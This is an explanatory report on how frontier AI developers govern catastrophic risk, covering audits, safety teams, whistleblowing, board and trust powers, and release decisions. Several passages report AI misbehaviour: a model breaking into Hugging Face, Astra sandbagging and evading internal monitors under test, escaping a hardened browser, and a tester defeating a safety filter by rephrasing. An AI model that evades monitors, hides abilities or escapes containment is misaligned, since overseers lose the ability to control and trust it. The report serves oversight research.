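- **The systems around it.** These include access controls, logs, monitoring and protection against theft of the weights.
- **The company's decisions.** Auditors would look at release approvals, the routes for raising a problem, and who can override a control.

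Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date fastest because users keep finding ways around safeguards. Testing also needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of decisions cost less and stay valid longer, but they cannot show that a model is safe. Even a well-tested model offers little protection if anyone in the building can copy its weights. Gomez and colleagues therefore see most value in combining model tests, audits of decisions and security checks, with some done more often than others. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three of them.

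To get the auditing skills it needs, a developer could hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. Staff auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm, but they are more likely to worry about offending the chief executive. Ordinary computer security auditors could do much of the work on logs and access, leaving the few people who understand frontier models free for the tests that need them.

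How much access auditors should have is harder to settle. They can learn something from policies and organisation charts, but to find out whether a safeguard was running they need interviews, incident records, logs and sometimes code. Every extra person with access to that information could leak it or have it stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest clearance levels, secure rooms and permissions that expire. They accept that audits would slow development and safety teams, and that standards for judging frontier models are still immature. They also cite an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that real independence is difficult in a fast-moving company run by its founders. That seems the most serious limit, because better audit methods won't fix it.

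No frontier developer is publicly known to have a full internal audit unit for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they scored a zero for internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of checks on how developers as a whole are run, as opposed to tests of particular models. Google and Meta belong to listed groups, which normally have internal auditors, but those auditors do not necessarily examine biological safeguards. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy but does not specify who does them or whether the reviewers report to the board.

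This may change soon. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to hire external auditors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A team that monitors models is not necessarily an audit unit, and one that reports to the head of research will be closer to a weak risk function.

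### One safety team or several

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial on 18 August.

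The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not dispute this. The two disagree about whether people in separate teams who share a boss still count as a Preparedness team.

OpenAI's reported reason for the change was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The change came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. There are better reasons to spread the work across teams. A biologist who sits with the engineers training a model can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may see the model only a few weeks before release. Product staff also find it easier to ignore safety if it is another department's job.

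Constantin's main concern was that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. That matters because some of the worst risks span several subjects. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's containment and monitoring, which would undermine its control of every other risk. A cybersecurity team might look for outside hackers using the model, while a self-improvement team measures how fast it does research. Either could assume that the other is checking whether the model can escape. One of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks before the reorganisation.

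The Safety Advisory Group could still bring the specialists' work together. Under the April 2025 framework, it reviews every release the framework covers, but in its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI wrote that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. If that wording is deliberate, OpenAI has weakened a central check while spreading out its specialists.

Critics also see a pattern in how OpenAI has reorganized its safety work. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under one vice-president in July, as Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety, prepared to leave. In bank terms, the people who take the risk now share a manager with the people who challenge them. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists three safety teams that OpenAI had already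 closed since 2024: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. According to the same article, Jan Leike, who helped found the Superalignment team, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to attractive products.

A reorganisation does not prove neglect. Dylan Scandinaro, who led Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, and there were no reports of job losses. Repeated changes still have a drawback, because new managers need time to learn what their predecessors were worried about. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that some employees saw the constant reshuffling as a sign of instability.

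A developer probably needs both specialists inside its product and research teams and one person outside those teams who has to assess the combined risk, can see all the evidence and does not depend on the head of research for promotion.

### Money and computing power

Safety work competes with products for computing power, so the share safety gets is some evidence of a company's priorities. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety during a sample week in July. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported the figure and noted that Anthropic's draft share prospectus gives no amount for safety spending. The prospectus calls the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear.

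OpenAI's new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reported that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol, and for any use of its Astra model with tools.

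Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research computing, while OpenAI's 20% is an addition to the computing used for certain tasks, so the figures don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as much computing to safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research in a week, and 30 of them go to training runs that need monitoring. A 20% overhead on those runs adds 6 units, which is less than 6% of the new total of 106.

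The figures also cover different work. OpenAI's is the cost of operating one safeguard and excludes its other safety research. Anthropic's covers safety work as the company defines it, in a single week that may not have been typical. Neither includes salaries, though a team studying how terrorists acquire materials may need a dozen experts and hardly any chips. A higher figure isn't always better, since OpenAI would look less committed to safety if an engineer halved the cost of its monitoring without causing it to miss any incidents.

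A company could provide better evidence by publishing the same measure every quarter, along with its definition of safety work and the number of people doing it. It could also disclose how often safety teams asked for computing power and did not get it. A drop in safety's share just before each major release would probably reveal more about the company's priorities than an annual average.

### Reporting problems from inside

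An employee may know that a safeguard is off long before an auditor does. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and the recipients of a complaint about the officer must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter.

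It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise a company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee offered an agreement with such a clause may reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and commits the company to investigating reports and correcting confirmed violations.

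Employees can report a problem only if they have enough information to notice it. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. An engineer who reads that every training run has monitoring can object if hers does not. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. However, an employee has to suspect something before asking.

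California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned that a customer was misusing a model would probably have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

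Even a good reporting channel does little for an employee who objects to the whole enterprise. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His public statement is weak evidence that Anthropic's channel failed, because he was not reporting a broken rule. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10% and kept his job, which suggests that employees can at least voice alarming opinions.

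More worrying signs include an advisory group that has never recommended against a release, or whose objections are never written down, and a reporting channel that receives nothing for a year at a company with thousands of staff. Such silence is more likely to reflect fear or ignorance than perfect compliance. If several safety leaders leave within months of each other, the board should interview them without their former managers present. The clearest sign is a dangerous model running without monitoring, as OpenAI's was when it broke into Hugging Face. The company had underestimated the model, and a risk function exists to challenge such estimates before anyone relies on them.

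## Giving the board the power to stop a release

If a chief executive overrules a safety warning, the board of directors is the last body inside the company that can stop the release. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who chooses the directors, because shareholders may lose money when a launch is late.

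### What the law asks of directors

Delaware's courts set the rules for most large American companies, including these two. In 1996, a Delaware judge considered whether the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company, had failed in their duty when staff made illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of wrongdoing reaches them. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty of oversight if they never set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

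In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the first test to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of the bacteria. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to tell it about contamination. The court let the shareholders' case go ahead because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

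A lower court followed the same reasoning in 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The judge found plausible the complaint's claim that directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem when they should have taken it as a warning. A frontier developer's board would resemble Blue Bell's or Boeing's if it had no committee for catastrophic risk and received no regular reports on what new models could do.

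Shareholders rarely win these cases. They must show bad faith, so directors who tried but judged poorly are not liable, and the Caremark judge called the claim possibly the hardest in company law to win. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, both without a final ruling against the directors. The money went to the companies, not to victims' families, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf. A board could probably meet the legal minimum with a committee that meets four times a year and asks weak questions.

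Courts also forgive directors for bad business risks more readily than for broken laws. In 2009, for example, a Delaware judge dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. This distinction matters under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A board that ignores a skipped safety test may now be ignoring a breach of the law, whereas before 2026 it was tolerating a risk.

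OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, the directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct. Courts will normally accept the balance struck by informed directors with no personal interest in the outcome, so the law protects such directors whether they delay a profitable model or release it.

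Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how the board strikes the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, so the $2 million threshold would apply, which is about 0.00013% of the company.

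### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confirmed this in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state.

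The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. For example, if a model scored just below OpenAI's High level for biology, the framework would require no extra safeguards and the chief executive could release it. If two testers thought the tests had missed something, the committee could still stop the release. The memorandum goes beyond ordinary public benefit status by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions.

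The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company share most of their directors, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A director could approve a revenue target for the company and then have to judge, for the Foundation, whether to delay the model that would meet it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals but that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation could also lose money from a delay. If the company were worth $1 trillion and a delay reduced that by 5%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on charity.

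OpenAI has reduced the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board on its safety committee. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

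OpenAI probably would not have chosen Christiano if it wanted a docile committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Still, he is one member of the committee and will have to persuade the others. The US government, which he advises on AI standards, will also lose some of his help, because he will now stay out of all its model evaluations and anything else there that concerns OpenAI.

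Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the new structure constrains OpenAI's directors any more than the old one did. He predicted in an interview with Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to loosen the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares. That is possible, but OpenAI would have to persuade those public officials to agree. Before 2025, OpenAI had not agreed such detailed terms for its safety committee with anyone outside the company.

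### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the five share classes in the prospectus.

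| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

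The founders' share of the vote stays at 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more shares. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC and any four can decide, so Dario Amodei does not control the founders' vote alone. He owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the special share, founders with such small stakes could hardly have kept control of the company.

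Besides choosing directors, the Trust has some influence over safety decisions, but it cannot block a model. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let it request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, and has promised it regular briefings. The original design also entitles the trustees to advance notice of some important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

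### Who would win at Anthropic

If Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approved the release of a model that the Trust believed could help someone make a biological weapon, the trustees could not cancel the launch. They could not dismiss the chief executive either, because their power is over directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could ask for an outside review, but it might take weeks, and customers could have the model by then.

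The trustees' best option would be to persuade the four directors they elected. Those directors do not have to obey, since their legal duty is to the company and its public purpose. If all four agreed, they could normally outvote the other three, order the chief executive to wait and replace him if he refused. But their votes might not be enough. Gioino says some board decisions need more than a simple majority, and Mowshowitz notes on the blog thezvi that one of the Trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest. Without that seat, the Trust would have three of the seven directors.

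If the four directors sided with management, the Trust could replace them, but it would have to find and elect new directors and get them to understand a complicated risk before Friday. The Trust therefore has a much better chance of stopping a release if it chose sceptical directors months earlier.

The founders' 50.1% block counts only on general matters, so they could not use it to remove the Trust's directors and would have to change the Trust itself. Gioino reports that before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Separate amendment rules now cover the Trust's share, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Overruling it would probably take longer than a dispute over one launch, so the Trust could delay the launch and then lose its powers. Trustees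 who expected that might not object at all.

People disagree about whether such an override is a flaw. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried thinks the override makes the structure workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. Both may be right, since a Trust under this threat can probably get a release delayed by a month more easily than it can end a profitable line of models.

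United founders would win any general vote against public shareholders, by 50.1% to 49.9%. But if one founder left and the other six split three to three, the founders' share would generally follow the votes of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders' share ends after a 450-day transition. Ordinary shareholders would then control general votes, and the Trust would keep its directors.

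If the founders want to delay and investors want to launch, the chief executive can withhold his approval, and investors cannot replace him. The Trust's directors could, but they are unlikely to dismiss him for being too careful, because the Trust was set up to protect the mission. Anthropic's structure is therefore strongest when its founders are cautious, and much weaker if all seven want to release something dangerous, which is when the public would most need the Trust to work.

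The trustees' independence also depends partly on the people they oversee, because the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the choice of five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board. Without such a rule, the company could release a dangerous model without telling the four directors, who would then have no chance to stop it.

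### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders also control shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where no outside body chooses the directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it listed in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

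All three companies have boards whose directors oversee risk in general, but none appears to have given a board committee explicit power to stop a model's release, as OpenAI has. Google DeepMind's safety councils consist of managers, and under Meta's framework, senior research and product leaders make release decisions. This may change, because the White House accord that all three companies joined calls for a board committee.

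A founder with a majority of the votes can delay a model for a year without worrying that shareholders will remove him, but nobody can easily overrule him if he rushes a release instead. Investors at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the same subject.

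Legal form is also easy to abandon when one person controls the company. According to teaching slides by Gadinis (2026), xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for only about a year before it became an ordinary company. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rulings on oversight no longer bind its directors.

### November 2023

The best test so far of a board's power over a frontier developer began on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do so because the non-profit's board controlled the business and had no duty to increase investors' profits.

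Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Many of them owned valuable equity, and Altman's dismissal put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

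OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened and published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

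Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly misinformed directors about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Taylor, by then chair of the board, responded by citing the review's findings.

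The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner claims that the board could not rely on what the chief executive told it, and a board in that position cannot oversee safety, whatever leads it to act. She does not claim that a dangerous model caused the dismissal. Gioino reports that former directors also testified in 2026, during Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

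The crisis showed that directors can use a lawful power and still lose in less than a week. It is weaker evidence about whether they could halt a release, because staff would probably accept a three-week delay more readily than the loss of a chief executive. The directors also gave the public almost no evidence for their decision. If they had shown staff test results in which a model helped design a virus, a revolt would have been much harder to organise.

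Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the episode to argue against guardians who appoint themselves and can override investors. The only earlier example they know of is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream brand in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that the brand would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts of Unilever followed, and it eventually gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed but the directors who distrusted him left, as did several researchers who cared about safety.

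This warning is serious, but it is based on two public failures. A guardian who quietly persuaded managers to delay a model would leave no public record for researchers to study. Both failures also began with a sudden public confrontation, so they are weak evidence about a committee that asks for changes months before a launch.

A LexBlog article gives another reason to doubt the value of structure. When the US Department of Defense pressed OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI did not visibly resist, although it had the more elaborate safeguards for its mission. Anthropic did resist, which the article attributes to its leader's conviction. One dispute cannot settle how much structure matters, but this one suggests that good rules cannot replace people willing to lose money. Directors also need authority, because without it even a determined director can do little except resign.

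### What a board needs in order to act

Directors cannot effectively refuse a release if all their information comes from people who want the product released. Blue Bell's board did not know about the listeria, although its managers did. A safety committee should receive the original test results along with management's summary, and be able to question the testers without the chief executive present. It also needs its own budget for outside experts. The Anthropic Trust's right to approve the reviewers of a risk report helps because a company that chooses its own reviewers may prefer lenient ones.

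The board also needs technical skill. Boeing's settlement required it to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety. Kolter and Christiano can both read a model's test results and notice what is missing. In October 2026, the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan knows how to decide whether a dangerous product is ready, a skill many AI researchers lack. But neither man is a specialist in AI, so they need expert advisers who do not work for the managers the committee is judging.

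The Trust has a similar gap. Its trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since 21 October, physicist Christopher Stubbs, CNA reported. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke, for example, may be well placed to assess how an AI model could disrupt the economy, but he is less likely to notice that a model has been hiding its abilities from testers.

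Even skilled directors can do little with a 200-page report they get the day before a launch except trust whoever wrote it. Delaying the launch is also harder by then, because the company may have announced the date and promised the model to customers. A board could require ten working days between receiving the final results and the launch, with an exception for urgent security fixes. It could also see early results while the model is still in training, when changes are easier to make.

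The default also matters. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee can intervene, but if it does nothing, a release goes ahead on the chief executive's decision. The committee would have more power if certain models could not be released until it voted. If it were distracted, it would then accidentally delay a launch that it might let through today. That risk seems acceptable for a model at OpenAI's Critical level, but requiring a vote on every minor update would give the directors too much paperwork.

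Finally, the board should keep a record of what it saw, who objected and why it decided as it did. Shareholders in Blue Bell and Boeing used their right to inspect company records to build their cases. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders may never learn of a warning that a director gives only by telephone. Lawyers sometimes prefer minutes with little detail because such minutes give opponents less to use, but they can also make it look as if nobody discussed the danger, as Blue Bell's directors found.

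A good record would also protect a board that says no. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had to defend their decision within hours to staff who were hearing other accounts from people they trusted. A committee that had recorded its concerns over three months, asked for specific changes and noted management's refusals would have much more evidence to show staff.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read OpenAI's memorandum with California and Anthropic's prospectus, and see who sits on the boards and committees. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it must announce most changes of director within four business days, so it would be hard for the Trust to remove a director in secret. Anthropic also published a 20-page Public Benefit Report in October 2026. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* describes the report's first section, which covers the company's aim of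 solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the report, managers describe their own work, and readers cannot use it to check what the managers told the board.

Outsiders generally cannot see the minutes, the test results that directors received or the advice they rejected. When a committee never objects, outsiders also cannot tell whether managers fix every problem early or the committee is weak. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is run, because the law requires it to disclose little.

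Christiano wants the world to judge developers, including OpenAI, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Boards could help by publishing a few figures each year, such as how many releases they reviewed, how many they delayed or changed, and how many days' notice they had before each launch. If a board reported only two days' notice for every launch, outsiders could see that it had little chance to stop one. These figures would reveal no dangerous details about the models.

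## Deciding whether a model can be released

Whoever approves a release needs to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards work and how much risk would remain. OpenAI's framework calls for this evidence for new public models and for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if those agents are a big enough advance. It also calls for a new assessment of an existing model if the company wants to let customers retrain it or download its weights, because they could then train away a safeguard that worked well on the company's own servers.

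### From test results to a decision

Before releasing a model with strong biology skills, a developer first tries to find the most the model can do. OpenAI does this by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings, because refusals would hide the model's abilities. It treats the result as a lower bound on those abilities, since attackers may later find better ways to use the model.

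The developer begins with quick automated tests. The model scores 82% on laboratory troubleshooting, above the 75% that the developer set beforehand as a warning sign. The developer then runs a slower study in which 40 volunteers with basic training attempt a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as growing a pathogen. Nine of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with two of the 20 without it.

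Staff compare these results with the capability threshold. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help, so no score settles whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Nine successes against two looks like meaningful help, so the developer treats the model as High.

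Engineers then list the ways someone could cause harm and choose a safeguard for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. In tests, the model's filter blocks 98% of dangerous questions, but one tester finds a phrasing that gets nearly all of them past the filter. The engineers fix the flaw and the testers start again.

The developer still has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. One attacker can ask a thousand questions, so a filter that blocks 98% of questions can still fail to stop that attacker. Staff have to judge how many people would try, how many would get past the filter and how often the company would catch them in time. OpenAI puts this assessment in a Safeguards Report, along with the routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the known gaps in that evidence. The report goes to OpenAI's advisory group,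 which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

Company leaders can release the whole model to everyone, limit its advanced biology skills to laboratories the company has checked, or wait. A limited release lets the developer watch how real customers use the model while few people could do harm with it, but it offers little protection if a single malicious customer could cause a disaster.

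### What clean tests can prove

Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous help 300 times and its safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The model could therefore still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. If one test failed, the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

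Even these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test. Attackers also search for a question that works, rather than picking questions at random, and then reuse it and share it.

OpenAI's figures for its Astra model show how much depends on these assumptions. OpenAI reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

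Separate classifiers screen for abuse in addition to the model's own refusals. If they caught 99% of the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, the share that succeed would fall from about 8.5% to about 1 in 1,200. This assumes that the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. If the same trick defeats both, the rate stays near 8.5%.

More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them and behaves differently. It might act well because it has noticed the test, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Because Astra was following instructions, the results show that OpenAI might not notice such behaviour,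 but not that Astra would do it unprompted.

Tests can also miss problems when a model is not deceiving its testers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test cannot reveal behavior that appears only after a model has been failing at a task for days.

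### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It differs from a risk report and a safety case in what it covers and when it appears.

| | System card | Risk report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One model or a few related ones | The company's public models and its riskiest internal ones | One system in one stated use |
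| Timing | At launch | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Before the decision it supports |
| Main content | Test results and safeguards | The total risk, and whether the benefits justify it | An argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence |
| Main weakness | Readers may not learn why the results were good enough | It may appear months after a launch | It can be persuasive and still depend on a false assumption |

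System cards are the easiest way to compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model as well as the test results, although it may redact sensitive parts. Outsiders usually see the card on launch day, when it is too late for their objections to delay the release.

Risk reports are better for finding safeguards that have weakened since launch. In them, Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases where its practice differed from its previous report, and explain its decisions to use risky new models internally between reports. Not every launch comes with a risk report, so Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.

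*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development as well as release, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train before considering whether to sell it.

For the biology model, the safety case might claim that a public release will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. An attacker could trick the model, steal its weights or take over the account of an approved laboratory, so the developer has to give evidence that its safeguards block each route. An untested route, such as the stolen account, is easier to notice in this kind of argument than in a long list of good test results.

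The developer has to state the conditions under which its argument for release holds. If the argument assumes that a filter checks every answer, switching the filter off removes the grounds for release. The developer should also state what evidence would prove the argument wrong, such as a customer getting past the filter twice in a month.

The people who write a safety case often want the release to go ahead, and it is easy to find evidence for a conclusion you already want. One remedy is to pay another team to write the best case against release. Anthropic does something similar by giving its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer the internal criticism of each risk report along with the report itself. After they approve the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both.

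### Astra's four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It came to this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

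OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the controls OpenAI listed on 7 August were adequate. The framework set no standard for judging that adequacy.

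By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

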